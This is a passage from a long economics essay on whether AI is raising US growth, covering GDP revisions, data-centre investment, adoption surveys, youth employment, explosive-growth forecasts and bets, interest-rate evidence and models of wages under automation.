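The 4.3 percent comes from *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026), by the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA). It is an annual rate. Output rose about 1.1 percent in three months and would rise 4.3 percent if that pace lasted a year. Growth varies too much between quarters for a single quarter to show AI's effect. In the last quarter of 2025 the rate was only 0.2 percent, according to *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Brown, 2026).

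The figures also change after publication. BEA first estimated growth in the latest quarter at 3.4 percent, then raised it to 4.3 percent. The Rio Times' *US Third Quarter Growth Revised Up to 4.3%* (2026) reports that the increase came largely from a revision to software prices. When software gets more expensive, statisticians have to decide how much of the rise is inflation and how much reflects a better product, which is hard when companies keep adding AI features. The revision of 0.9 percentage points is larger than most estimates of what AI has added to annual growth so far.

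### Building AI and using it

AI can raise GDP in two ways. Companies build data centres, which counts as investment, and people who use AI may produce more. Only the second is evidence that AI makes the economy more productive, because building a data centre adds to GDP even if nobody ever uses it.

No agency publishes a figure for AI investment. In *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), who work at the Federal Reserve, approximate AI investment's contribution to growth by adding up software, data centres, power facilities and computer equipment, then adjusting for trade. This adjustment matters because much of the equipment is imported. If a US company installs $100 million of chips made in Taiwan, investment and imports both rise by $100 million. The Bureau of Economic Analysis subtracts imports when it calculates GDP, so the net effect on GDP is zero.

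A second Federal Reserve staff paper, *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), documents the boom. Plans for new data centres passed $1 trillion in 2025, up from almost $300 billion in 2024, according to JRJ's summary of the paper, *美联储论文揭示AI繁荣背后现实落差* (2026). Carollo and colleagues expect investment related to data centres to run at more than $880 billion a year by the end of 2027, or over 2 percent of GDP. Brookings' *Financing the AI buildout* (2026) projects more, an average of 3.6 percent of GDP a year through 2032.

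The staff paper estimates that about half of data-centre spending goes on imports, so a rise in spending worth 1 percent of GDP adds about half a point to growth that year. It adds nothing the next year unless spending rises again, because growth depends on the change in spending, not its level. The consultancy Capital Economics puts the contribution at roughly 0.3 points in 2025 and expects about the same for 2026, according to CBS News' *Data centers are unpopular — and a powerful motor of economic growth*.

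Khaleej Times' *US economy roars ahead in third quarter, inflation remains high in October* (2026) reports that business spending on equipment grew at an annual rate of 21.8 percent in the latest quarter, while imports of all kinds took 2.58 percentage points off GDP growth. Counting the equipment but not the imports greatly overstates what AI construction adds to the economy. For the same reason, a collapse in AI spending would reduce GDP by less than the size of the spending suggests, at least before any effect on share prices.

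The gains from using AI are harder to find. Suppose a law firm pays $1 million for AI services and does no more legal work than before. The AI company's contribution to GDP rises by $1 million and the law firm's falls by the same amount. GDP rises only if the firm does more or better work, or if people it no longer needs produce something elsewhere. Soto and colleagues compare output per hour in industries that are highly exposed to AI (information, finance, and professional and business services) with the rest. Productivity has grown faster in the exposed industries, but it also did before AI was widely used, and the trends have been fairly stable. A widening gap in growth rates would be better evidence of gains from using AI.

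The construction boom has made some technology more expensive. Consumer prices for a group of products that includes computers, software and video equipment rose almost 8 percent in the year to March 2026, after falling about 3 percent a year for three years. Carollo and colleagues link this partly to data centres' demand for memory chips and storage. Delivery times for some gas turbines have risen from two years to more than five. Shortages like these are normal early in a boom, but explosive growth requires machine workers to get cheaper and new capacity to start operating quickly.

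### Many users, few of them heavy

Surveys of AI use differ widely. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the U.S. Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that the Census Bureau found about 18 percent of firms using AI at the end of 2025, and the staff paper puts the figure at about 20 percent. Other surveys in the paper range from 58 to 78 percent. The American Action Forum's *Business Use of Artificial Intelligence* describes a survey of nearly 6,000 senior managers in four countries, in which 69 percent of businesses reported using AI.

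Much of the gap comes from the wording of the question, the choice of firms and the weight each firm gets. The Census Bureau asks about AI use in the past two weeks. Large firms are more likely to use AI, so giving them more weight raises the measured rate of use.

The surveys are more consistent on how lightly firms use AI. More than 40 percent of US workers use it at work, but only about 10 percent do so every day. Firms tend to use it in a few departments, such as IT and marketing, and relatively little in research and development, where its use matters most to the case for explosive growth. *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) surveyed executives at typical US firms and also found adoption widespread but shallow. The executives thought AI had made their firms more productive, but the measured gains were smaller than the perceived ones. METR's developers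 also overestimated how much AI improved their own productivity.

### Has the payoff begun?

Early in 2026 the economist Erik Brynjolfsson, who co-wrote the customer-support study, argued in the *Financial Times* that the payoff had started. He put US productivity growth in 2025 at about 2.7 percent, nearly double the average of the previous decade, according to The Decoder's *Stanford's Brynjolfsson sees AI boosting US productivity*. Output had grown strongly while revisions had removed about 403,000 jobs from the count, so fewer people had produced more. (Brynjolfsson co-founded a company that helps businesses adopt AI.)

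His interpretation rests on the productivity J-curve, an idea from his earlier research with Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson. Official figures understate progress while firms are investing and overstate it when the investment pays off. For example, a firm with 100 workers making 100 units might take ten of them off production to redesign the business around AI, so that output falls to 90. Measured productivity drops 10 percent because statisticians don't count the redesign as output. Later the ten workers return to production and the firm makes 115 units. Measured productivity then rises 28 percent, although the firm makes only 15 percent more than it did at the start. On a graph, the dip and the rise look like a J.

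The computer age offers a precedent. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that it was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics, and US productivity growth took roughly another decade to pick up (Messer, 2026, *AI is everywhere except in the GDP numbers*).

The evidence for a payoff in 2025 has weakened since Brynjolfsson wrote. He cited GDP growth of 3.7 percent for the last quarter of the year. BEA's *GDP Price Index* (2026) lists a first official estimate of 1.4 percent, and later revisions have brought it down to 0.2. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) now puts productivity growth between the 2024 and 2025 averages at 2.3 percent in *Productivity and Costs* (2026). Its figures for each period are:

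| Period | Growth in output per hour, per year |
|---|---|
| 2007 to 2019 | 1.5% |
| 2023 | 2.0% |
| 2024 | 3.2% |
| 2025 | 2.3% |
| Year to the third quarter of 2026 | 2.1% |

Productivity has clearly grown faster than it did in the 2010s, but growth peaked in 2024 and has slowed since, while AI use has spread. Batten's *U.S. Productivity Jumped in Q3; Unit Labor Costs Fell* dates the acceleration to the beginning of 2023, weeks after the release of ChatGPT. Carollo and colleagues, who finished most of their analysis in June 2026, conclude that most of the pickup probably has causes that predate the spread of generative AI, though they expect AI to have large and lasting effects eventually.

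The size of the pickup also counts against AI as the main cause. Since late 2019, output per hour has grown 0.7 percentage points a year faster than in the previous business cycle, so it is now almost 5 percent higher than it would have been at the earlier rate. The last section roughly estimated that AI had raised TFP by about 0.3 percent by mid-2026. With the extra investment that follows, AI would have raised output per hour by perhaps 0.5 percent, about a tenth of the pickup.

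The Decoder's main objection is weaker. It is that spending on AI infrastructure may have produced the growth. But half the money went abroad, so construction added only about 0.3 percentage points to GDP growth. Even if the construction had needed no labour, it would explain less than half a percentage point of the productivity growth in 2025.

Alex Imas and Ben Moll doubt that double-digit growth is near, but Imas agrees with Brynjolfsson on this question. In March 2026 he wrote in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* that a large upward revision to productivity showed signs of AI gains. BLS had made that revision by lowering its count of hours worked, with output unchanged. AI would reduce the hours needed for the same output, but so would anything else that let firms manage with fewer workers.

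The J-curve is hard to test with these data, because weak productivity could mean that firms are still investing, and strong productivity could mean that the investment has started to raise output. Testing the theory therefore requires separate evidence that firms have reorganised. The surveys suggest that most have barely begun, so 2025 seems early for the investment to raise productivity, though it could still do so later.

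### Jobs, especially first jobs

US employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, after adding an average of 67,000 a month over the previous year, according to IBTimes UK's *US Payrolls Remain Virtually Flat in November*. Unemployment still fell to 4 percent because the labour force shrank too. It had about a million fewer people than a year earlier, and economists point to retirement and tighter immigration. If AI had pushed many people out of work and they had given up looking, the number of people outside the labour force who want a job should have risen, but it fell by 547,000 in November. There was no wave of layoffs either, as new claims for unemployment benefits were at a 57-year low in late November.

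The strongest evidence of an effect is for young workers. A study by Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, which the staff paper discusses, found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen 16 percent relative to older workers in the same occupations and to workers in less exposed ones. Firms seem to have hired fewer beginners but not fired many people. This makes sense if AI is best at the simple, well-documented tasks that firms give to beginners, while experienced staff know things about the business that no one has written down.

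Economists disagree about how much of the 16 percent AI caused. Technology companies also cut costs after hiring too many people in earlier years. Comparing young and older workers in the same occupation removes anything that affects both equally, but a hiring freeze for any reason hits people looking for a first job hardest. Other research finds similar declines among the young but no clear effect on total employment. Patria.cz's *Umělá inteligence jde zatím jen po povrchu* reports on a survey by Federal Reserve economists in which large firms expected AI to reduce their workforce and smaller firms often expected slight growth. Firms in a New York Fed survey retrained workers affected by AI more often than they laid them off.

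The occupations most exposed to AI employ a fairly small part of the workforce, so even a large effect there might not show up in the national unemployment rate.

### What the start of explosive growth would look like

Suppose AI's total contribution to output is now 0.3 percent. In one scenario it rises by 0.3 percentage points every year, and in the other it doubles every year. The table shows how much AI adds to annual growth in each scenario, ignoring compounding.

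| Year | Steady gains | Doubling gains |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 points | 0.3 points |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 0.3 | 2.4 |
| 5 | 0.3 | 4.8 |
| 6 | 0.3 | 9.6 |
| 7 | 0.3 | 19.2 |
| 8 | 0.3 | 38.4 |

The two futures are identical in the first year, and the difference between them in the second is a third the size of the latest revision to quarterly GDP. Only in the fourth or fifth year would the difference stand out from ordinary booms and revisions. By then, growth of 30 percent would be three or four years away. The doubling might not continue, since weak links could stop it at any stage, but we can't tell from ordinary growth today which path the economy is on.

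More detailed figures should give earlier warning. Productivity growth would speed up for several years, starting in the industries that use AI most. Soto and colleagues would also look for lasting changes in employment among exposed workers and for signs that the investment was raising productivity. If robots were starting to multiply, manufacturing output should be growing fast, but US factories produced only 1.3 percent more in the third quarter than a year earlier, and only 0.4 percent more per hour. Investment would also have to spread from data centres to power stations, machinery and mines, and rise well above 2 or 3 percent of GDP.

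The software loop might not show up in any of these figures at first, because better algorithms inside a few AI companies add little to GDP until customers use them.

The data rule out the fastest timetables. Actual investment in AI in 2025 was far below *GATE*'s default plan. Musk's forecast of double-digit growth has until June 2027 to come true, but the US economy would have to grow more than four times as fast as it did over the past year. If growth stayed at 2 percent for a few more years while AI could do most office work and firms used it heavily, that would be much stronger evidence for weak links than slow growth is today, when only one worker in ten uses AI every day.

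## Forecasts, bets and interest rates

Growth figures may take four or five years to show whether AI's effects are adding up or multiplying. Until then, predictions rest on judgement. Economists and AI researchers have made numerical forecasts, and a few people have bet on them. Anyone who buys a 30-year bond is also making an implicit forecast, usually without thinking about AI.

### What economists expect if AI improves rapidly

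Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, surveyed 69 economists, 52 people from AI companies and policy institutes, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of unusually accurate predictions, and 401 members of the public. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took eight hours on average. Respondents gave probabilities for three scenarios for AI in 2030:

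- **Slow:** AI is a capable assistant. It can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day.
- **Moderate:** AI can do almost all such jobs that take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can.
- **Rapid:** AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. It finishes years of research in months or days, and robots can help in any home or factory.

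A capability counted only if AI could do the work as cheaply and reliably as a person. On average, economists gave the slow scenario a 39 percent chance, the moderate one 47 percent and the rapid one 14 percent. They then forecast growth, both overall and assuming the rapid scenario comes true. The table shows the median forecasts for average annual US GDP growth.

| Group | 2025–29, overall | 2025–29, if rapid | 2045–49, overall | 2045–49, if rapid | 80% range for 2045–49, if rapid |
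|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% | 1.0–7.0% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% | 2.3–9.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% | 1.0–7.0% |
| Public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% | 2.5–7.1% |

The median economist expects growth of only 3.5 percent a year in the late 2040s, even if machines outperform people at most tasks by 2030. That is slower than the 4.1 percent the United States averaged from 1951 to 1973.

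The reason economists gave most often was slow and uneven adoption. Electricity, cars and personal computers all took decades to raise productivity. Economists also mentioned an ageing population, lower immigration, trade wars, and shortages of energy, chips and data centres. Some thought that rapid progress could itself reduce growth if it caused unrest or if many people stopped working. Respondents with the highest growth forecasts tended to expect major scientific breakthroughs, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the survey, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*.

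Growth theory partly supports the low forecasts for the 2020s, because machines that cost about as much as the workers they replace would hardly change the growth rate at first. The forecasts for the late 2040s are harder to defend this way, because machine workers would have to stay expensive for another 15 years or more, or something else would have to limit growth for that long.

The sample is also small. Karger and colleagues contacted 4,866 experts and ended up with 121 respondents, only two of them from their list of well-known economists. Karger and colleagues suspect that respondents stayed too close to past growth rates, which the survey displayed prominently. The programming test in the slow scenario for 2030 also roughly matches what AI can do at the end of 2026, so respondents who thought that scenario more likely than not probably underestimated AI.

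Better AI might not change economists' growth forecasts much, though. Disagreement about how fast AI will improve accounts for only 0.3 percent of the variation in their forecasts for 2030, while disagreement about how much growth a given level of AI would bring accounts for 16 percent. Nearly all the rest reflects each economist's own uncertainty. Even if the rapid scenario were certain, the median economist's forecast would be less than a percentage point higher.

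The way a survey asks about growth may affect the answer. Korinek and colleagues asked 10,980 US adults when AI would be able to do each of eight cognitive tasks, how widely people would use it, how much it would raise productivity, whether it would replace workers or help them, and how long a displaced worker would take to find a new job. They put the median answers into their model. The result was close to their "substantial" scenario, with GDP about 8 percent higher by 2030 than without AI, which means growth of a little over 4 percent a year from mid-2026. When Karger and colleagues asked the public directly for a growth rate, the median answer was 2.4 percent.

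The samples were different, and the median answers to five questions may not describe any one person's view. But people seem to expect more from AI when they think about what it will do than when they think about GDP. We can't tell from the surveys which answer is better. The answer based on what AI will do depends on Korinek and colleagues' model being right, and the answer about GDP may just repeat the familiar growth rate.

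### Why the two camps don't converge

*Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) collects 14 published estimates of how much AI will add to annual growth. Ten fall between about 0.1 and 1.5 percentage points. Most come from economists at universities, banks and international institutions. Cunningham's chart of the wider debate shows almost all economists below 3 points and AI insiders above that, some as high as 30.

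The two largest numbers in the collection, 18 and 30 points, aren't really forecasts. The first is what happens in Korinek and Suh's model if full automation takes 20 years. The second comes from *GATE*. Cunningham quotes its lead author, Ege Erdil, as saying he doesn't personally expect US growth to average 30 percent over the next ten years.

Cunningham concluded that the two camps disagree about AI rather than economics, while Karger and colleagues found the opposite. Both could be right about the people they studied. The AI experts in the survey expected growth of at most 5.3 percent, far below the 10 to 20 percent that Amodei has suggested, so the survey may have missed the people with the most extreme views.

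Debate hasn't brought the two sides' forecasts closer together. Asterisk's *Why can’t technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) describes a 2022 tournament in which 89 superforecasters and 80 AI experts estimated the chance that the world economy would grow more than 15 percent in some year before 2100. The median estimate was initially 5 percent among superforecasters and 25 percent among AI experts. The groups then read each other's arguments and could win rewards for predicting each other's answers. Afterwards, the superforecasters' median fell to 2.5 percent, while the AI experts' stayed at 25 percent. In a follow-up study, 22 people with opposing views on AI each spent 20 to 80 hours learning to summarize the other side's case to its satisfaction, but their forecasts didn't converge either.

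Matt Clancy, a sceptic who wrote the essay, thinks the arguments on both sides are weak. Growth models can produce explosive growth or business as usual, depending on their inputs. People therefore rely on beliefs they formed over a lifetime, mostly from evidence unrelated to AI.

Weak evidence can leave a sceptic and an AI expert far apart even when both update their forecasts correctly. Suppose a piece of evidence is twice as likely to appear if explosive growth is coming as if it isn't. It should raise the sceptic's probability of explosive growth from 2.5 percent to 4.9 percent and the expert's from 25 percent to 40 percent, which widens the gap between them in percentage points. Bringing the sceptic to 25 percent would take evidence 13 times as likely in one case as in the other. A few more years of ordinary GDP figures won't provide evidence that strong, because the early years look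 so similar with or without explosive growth ahead, but robot factories that doubled their output every year might.

### Odds on different questions

Published probabilities of explosive growth range from 2.5 to 65 percent, but part of that spread comes from asking different things.

| Who | What would have to happen | Condition | Deadline | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson, 2021 | World output grows more than 30% in a year | None | 2100 | "Plausible but far from certain", in outline |
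| Superforecasters, 2022 | World output grows more than 15% in a year | None | 2100 | 2.5% |
| AI experts, 2022 | Same | None | 2100 | 25% |
| Clancy, 2023 | Growth at least ten times the past century's rate, for ten years or more | AI does most or all human tasks | None | 10–20% |
| Besiroglu, 2023 | Same | Same | None | 65% |
| Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023 | World output at least 30% above its earlier peak within a year | AI can broadly replace human labour | 2100 | About 50% |
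| Erdil, November 2026 | An intelligence explosion produces AI better than any human expert | None | 2029 | About 20% |

Besiroglu's 65 percent applies only if AI can do nearly everything people do, which he thought about 80 percent likely this century. Multiplying the two gives 52 percent, which is fairer to compare with the tournament's figures because they already include the chance that such AI never arrives. The events still differ, since Besiroglu had in mind growth of about 20 percent a year for a decade, while the tournament required only a single year above 15 percent.

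The 50 percent estimate that Karger and colleagues cite is for only one year of growth, but at a higher rate. It is lower than Besiroglu's own 65 percent from the same year, possibly because of the higher threshold, the deadline or his co-author's doubts.

In a debate that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel hosted in November, Erdil gave his latest forecast, a median date of 2040 for full automation, which measures what AI can do rather than economic growth. In an earlier discussion at Epoch AI, he and his colleague Matthew Barnett differed by a factor of two or three on how long it would take to reach milestones such as sustained growth above 5 percent. People who agree that explosive growth is likely this century can still give very different odds for 2035.

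### Putting money on it

A bet forces people to settle on one question. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets out the terms that Ben Moll and four others agreed in August. William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen win if US GDP per person, after inflation, rises at least 15 percent above its previous peak within a year, in any quarter up to the end of 2033. Otherwise Moll and Andrew Ho win. (Imas, who wrote with Moll about double-digit growth, isn't a party to the bet.)

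The peak is the highest GDP per person reached at least a year before the quarter in question, so a rebound from a deep recession doesn't count. Only humans count toward the population, even if official statistics one day include AI systems. The side betting on fast growth has staked $60,000 against $240,000, and the payments will be adjusted for inflation.

At these 4-to-1 odds, the fast-growth side breaks even if its chance of winning is 20 percent. That side presumably thinks the chance is higher and the other side thinks it is lower, so 20 percent isn't a consensus forecast.

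Even this is a little too simple, because an extra dollar is worth less to richer people. If explosive growth made the winners twice as rich, an extra dollar might be worth half as much to them. Winning $4 would then be worth only as much to them as $2 is today, and they would need at least a 33 percent chance of winning to take the bet. This applies less to MacAskill, because his $40,000 would go to a charity that works on AI safety or similar risks.

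Barnett made two earlier bets at the same odds, described in Bet On It's *Explosive Growth Bet*. He beats the economist Bryan Caplan if world output rises 30 percent above its previous yearly peak in any year before 2043. He beats Ted Sanders if either world output or world energy use rises that much. The threshold is higher than in Moll's bet, but the deadline is nine years later, so the same break-even probability of 20 percent doesn't imply the same view of AI.

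Caplan thinks political bottlenecks will prevent explosive growth. He asks how world output could more than double in a year when some building permits take a decade, although the bet requires growth of only 30 percent. He also concedes that Barnett will probably win an earlier bet between them about AI. They set the stakes of the growth bet in shares of the S&P 500 instead of dollars, because $2,000 would be trivial in 2043 if Barnett was right.

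### What interest rates should reveal

Bond buyers face the same problem as Barnett, because lending money for 30 years is less attractive if they expect to be enormously rich when they get it back. *AGI and the EMH* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) uses this idea to test what financial markets expect from AI. If investors expected explosive growth, they would save less and borrow more, which would push up the real interest rate (the rate after inflation) until saving was worthwhile.

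The standard formula is

1 + r = (1 + ρ)(1 + g)^γ

Here r is the real interest rate, ρ (rho) measures people's impatience and g is the expected growth of their consumption. The exponent γ (gamma) measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value to people as they get richer. If γ is 1, someone twice as rich values it half as much. With that γ and a ρ of 1 percent, growth of 2 percent a year gives a real interest rate of 3 percent, and growth of 30 percent gives 31 percent. If γ were 2, growth of 30 percent would give 71 percent.

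A risk of human extinction would also raise interest rates, because people would save less for a future they might not live to see. Rates should therefore be high if investors expect powerful AI soon, whether they think it will make them rich or kill them. But 30- to 50-year real rates were low when Chow and colleagues wrote, so they argued that either AI of this kind was decades away or markets were badly wrong.

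Rates still weren't high in 2025, when 30-year inflation-protected US government bonds paid about 2.5 percent above inflation. In a March 2026 Mercatus Center interview, *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI*, Halperin discussed why Silicon Valley's growth expectations hadn't yet shown up in interest rates.

The test is much better at detecting near-certainty of explosive growth than a moderate probability of it. Suppose investors think the economy will grow either 2 percent a year for 30 years, or 2 percent a year for ten years and then 30 percent a year for twenty. In the second case they end up 232 times as rich as they are today. With ρ at 1 percent and γ at 1, a dollar due in 30 years is worth 41 cents today if growth stays slow and about a third of a cent if it explodes. The price of a bond paying that dollar is the average of the two values, weighted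 by their probabilities.

| Probability of explosive growth | 30-year real interest rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 3.4% |
| 20% | 3.8% |
| 50% | 5.4% |
| 80% | 8.6% |
| 100% | 21.1% |

If investors gave explosive growth a 20 percent chance, the break-even probability in Moll's bet, the rate would rise by only 0.8 percentage points. Government borrowing or central-bank policy could easily hide a change of that size. Low rates are therefore good evidence that investors as a group don't think explosive growth is nearly certain, but weak evidence about whether they give it a smaller chance.

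### Why AI might lower interest rates instead

The formula assumes everyone has the average income, but AI could make shareholders much richer while workers lose their wages. A worker who expects consumption to fall 3 percent a year would accept a real interest rate of −2 percent, because saving is the only protection. The economist Caleb Maresca built a model with different kinds of households and found that growth could rise from 2 to 11 percent while the safe interest rate fell to nearly zero (abstract reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates*, 2026). In this model, the extra return on shares over safe assets rises from 6 percent to more than 20 percent, so shares might be a better guide than bonds to what investors expect from AI.

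Uncertainty can also lower rates, because people save more when they don't know what is coming. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) argues that the kind of growth also matters. If some of it arrives as products nobody can buy today, such as a cure for dementia, people might save more to afford them. The historical evidence is mixed. Chow and colleagues found that countries with faster growth tend to have higher real interest rates, but several earlier studies found a weak or negative relationship.

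New AI models offer a more direct test, because investors learn from each release how fast AI is improving. Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, studied US government bonds around the dates of 30 releases by Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term interest rates fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points for some bonds, and were still lower six weeks later. The falls were concentrated around releases after which forecasters on the website Metaculus expected general AI sooner. Rates therefore tended to fall around good news about AI, whereas the simple formula predicts that faster growth raises them.

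With γ at 2, that formula implies that the average release cut investors' expectations of annual consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points. If the effects of all 30 releases had lasted and added up, they would have cut expected growth by about 1.5 points, which is most of normal growth. That is hard to believe, so the formula is probably missing something. Maresca's account is one possible explanation. Another is that AI would improve the government's finances and make its bonds safer. Andrews and Farboodi conclude that investors take the possibility of transformative AI seriously, but they can't tell from their data which explanation is right.

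A related study, *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), separates open models, which anyone can download, from closed ones, which companies keep to themselves. Andrews and Farboodi, summarizing this research, report that interest rates fell around closed releases and rose around open ones. Investors may expect open models to spread the gains more widely, though other explanations are possible.

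Companies' spending points towards faster growth. In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) calculate that the five largest US technology firms risk bankruptcy unless their profits grow in line with their investment. They infer high but very uncertain expectations for GDP growth. However, a firm can also earn those profits by taking business from competitors or replacing workers, and neither has to make the whole economy grow 30 percent a year.

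## Wages, labour's share of income and comparative advantage

Companies that earn their profits by replacing workers shift income from wages to capital, but workers don't necessarily end up poorer. The average wage is output per worker times labour's share of income. If output per worker grows tenfold while labour's share falls from 60 percent to 12 percent, the average wage doubles.

If the economy grows fast enough, wages can rise even while labour's share of income falls sharply. After ten years of growth at 30 percent a year with a constant workforce, the labour share could fall to 4.4 percent before the average wage dropped below its starting level. With 2 percent growth, the average wage would drop below its starting level if the share fell below 49 percent.

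Trammell and Korinek find that full automation pushes the labour share towards zero under almost any standard assumptions, but that wages could rise or fall. The effect on wages depends largely on whether machines are perfect substitutes for people or only very good ones. Suppose the elasticity of substitution between them is 5, and machines multiply until output is 100 times as large. Under the standard formula, wages rise to 2.5 times their old level, even if people get no better at their work, while the labour share falls from 60 percent to 1.5 percent. With perfect substitutes, more machines wouldn't raise wages at all.

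### Rising wages, then a collapse

So far, wages have risen alongside automation. The median American earned about 50 percent more in 2022 than in 1974 after inflation, as the economics blogger Noah Smith (2024) points out in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*. In Korinek and Suh's model, where machines take over ever more complex tasks, automation can later push wages down.

Every task in their model is essential. When machines take over another task, output rises because machines are more plentiful than people, which makes the remaining human tasks more valuable. But the people who used to do the task crowd into the remaining ones, where each extra worker adds less. The table applies their production function to an economy with ten units of machinery per worker and an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.5. A worker and a unit of machinery are equally good at any task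 both can do.

| Tasks machines can do | Output (start = 1) | Wage (start = 1) | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 50% | 3.6 | 3.3 | 91% |
| 70% | 7.2 | 4.7 | 65% |
| 80% | 9.6 | 3.7 | 38% |
| 90% | 11.0 | 1.2 | 11% |
| 91% or more | 11 | 1 | 9% |

Wages peak when machines can do about 70 percent of tasks. Beyond 91 percent, so few tasks are left for people that some have to return to tasks machines can also do. An extra worker then adds no more to output than an extra machine.

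With more machinery, wages peak later and higher. With 100 units per worker, they would peak at about 90 percent automation, at 30 times their starting level. With unlimited machinery, they would reach 100 times their starting level at 90 percent automation and 10,000 times at 99 percent, because output would depend entirely on the few tasks people still had to do. Once machines can do the last task, though, the wage falls back to its starting level, however much machinery there is. The fall can be sudden. In an example from Korinek and Suh with an elasticity of 0.2, wages drop by about 85 percent, starting when machines can do around 83 percent of tasks.

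Since investment keeps adding machinery, wages depend on a race between automation and investment. With the settings that Korinek and Suh use, output can grow at most 18 percent a year in the long run. If some tasks always remain for people, their formulas give these results:

| Share of remaining human tasks that machines take over each year | Long-run wage growth per year |
|---|---|
| 1% | 2% |
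| 9% | 18% |
| 12% | 12% |
| 17% | 2% |
| More than 18% | None, after a collapse |

Faster automation is good for wages up to a pace of 9 percent. At 12 percent, wages still grow 12 percent a year, but output grows 18 percent, so the labour share shrinks towards zero. Jones and Tonetti's rough estimate of the historical US pace is 1.7 percent, far below the level at which faster automation starts to slow wage growth.

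Korinek and Suh also simulate cases in which no tasks are left that only people can do. If machines can do everything after 20 years, wages rise a little and then collapse before the 20 years are up. If it takes five years, wages collapse after about three. In another simulation, a burst of automation still leaves many harder tasks for people. Wages collapse at first, but investment catches up and they start to grow again around the ninth year.

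Trammell and Korinek consider the early rise in wages robust, but not the depth of the later fall. The table assumes that a person does the work of one unit of machinery. If a person could do the work of ten units, the wage after full automation would be ten times as high, and no one can determine the right number from today's data.

Not all workers' wages would follow the average. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (Jackson and Kanik, 2026) divides workers by their relationship to AI. Those whom AI can replace, such as translators and routine programmers, earn less as it improves. The model assumes that AI helps doctors and teachers but doesn't replace them, and their wages rise in line with GDP. The wages of people who build AI rise faster than GDP. If one company had a monopoly on AI, it would charge more, so the wages of replaceable workers would fall less, but total output would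 be smaller.

### The case from comparative advantage

Smith accepts that AI may become better than people at every task, but argues that most people could still have well-paid jobs. His argument rests on comparative advantage, the principle that a worse producer can still gain by specialising where its disadvantage is smallest. The principle works because the better producer's time or capacity is limited. A venture capitalist who types faster than any secretary still hires one, because typing would take time away from making deals.

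Compute is the limited resource for AI. In Smith's example, a unit of compute produces $1,000 of value in a one-hour doctor's appointment, and a human doctor produces $200. The same unit would produce $2,000 in electrical engineering. Suppose also that the human doctor could produce only $20 an hour as an engineer.

| Who does what | Medicine | Engineering | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is the doctor, the person is the engineer | $1,000 | $20 | $1,020 |
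| The person is the doctor, AI is the engineer | $200 | $2,000 | $2,200 |

Suppose AI is five times as good as a person at medicine and a hundred times as good at engineering. If the same computing time can produce either $1,000 of medicine or $2,000 of engineering, it is better used for engineering, so the person keeps the medical job. Adding more chips doesn't remove this trade-off as long as every chip has some other use.

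Smith adds that people in a very rich society might pay a lot for this work. If income per person reached $10 million a year, nobody would hesitate to pay $2,000 for a doctor's appointment.

Comparative advantage guarantees that people can find some gainful work if they accept low enough pay, but it doesn't guarantee a good wage. Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, points out that the principle is compatible with any wage, including one too low to buy enough food.

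Even the guarantee that people will have some work depends on simplifying assumptions. *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies* objects that such assumptions fail in situations far from the one economists designed the model for. Textbook examples, for instance, usually ignore the cost of dealing with the weaker partner. If an hour of a person's work is worth $1 but takes $1.50 of compute to check, an employer would do better without it.

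Smith also worries about the speed of change. AI might take over medicine for a decade, until there were better uses for the compute. The work would then return to people, but medical schools would have decayed in the meantime.

### What it costs to copy an hour of work

Suppose AI needs 2 units of compute to do what a person does in an hour, and a unit costs $5. An employer can get the work done for $10 and has no reason to pay a person more than that. In general,

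wage ≤ compute needed to copy the work × price of compute

If a unit of compute falls to 50 cents, the most a person can earn from that work falls to $1 an hour. Better software can do the same without any fall in the price of compute. If AI needs only 0.2 units instead of 2, the ceiling is $1 even at $5 a unit. (These are dollars of constant purchasing power, so cheaper goods don't make up for the fall.)

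The doctor in Smith's example is safe at first. If one appointment with the AI is worth five ordinary ones, the AI needs a fifth of a unit of compute to match an hour of the doctor's work. At $2,000 a unit, that compute costs $400, twice the value of what the doctor produces in the hour. But if compute becomes so plentiful that an extra unit earns only $500 in engineering, matching the doctor's hour costs $100, and the doctor's pay has to fall by half.

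Smith replies to this kind of objection that cheaper AI makes society richer, which raises demand for AI's best uses and so keeps its opportunity cost high. That is possible, but the price of compute would have to rise as fast as software reduces the amount needed. Epoch AI estimates that AI prices fall by a factor of 13 a year. At that rate, a wage ceiling of $10 an hour would drop to about 6 cents in two years.

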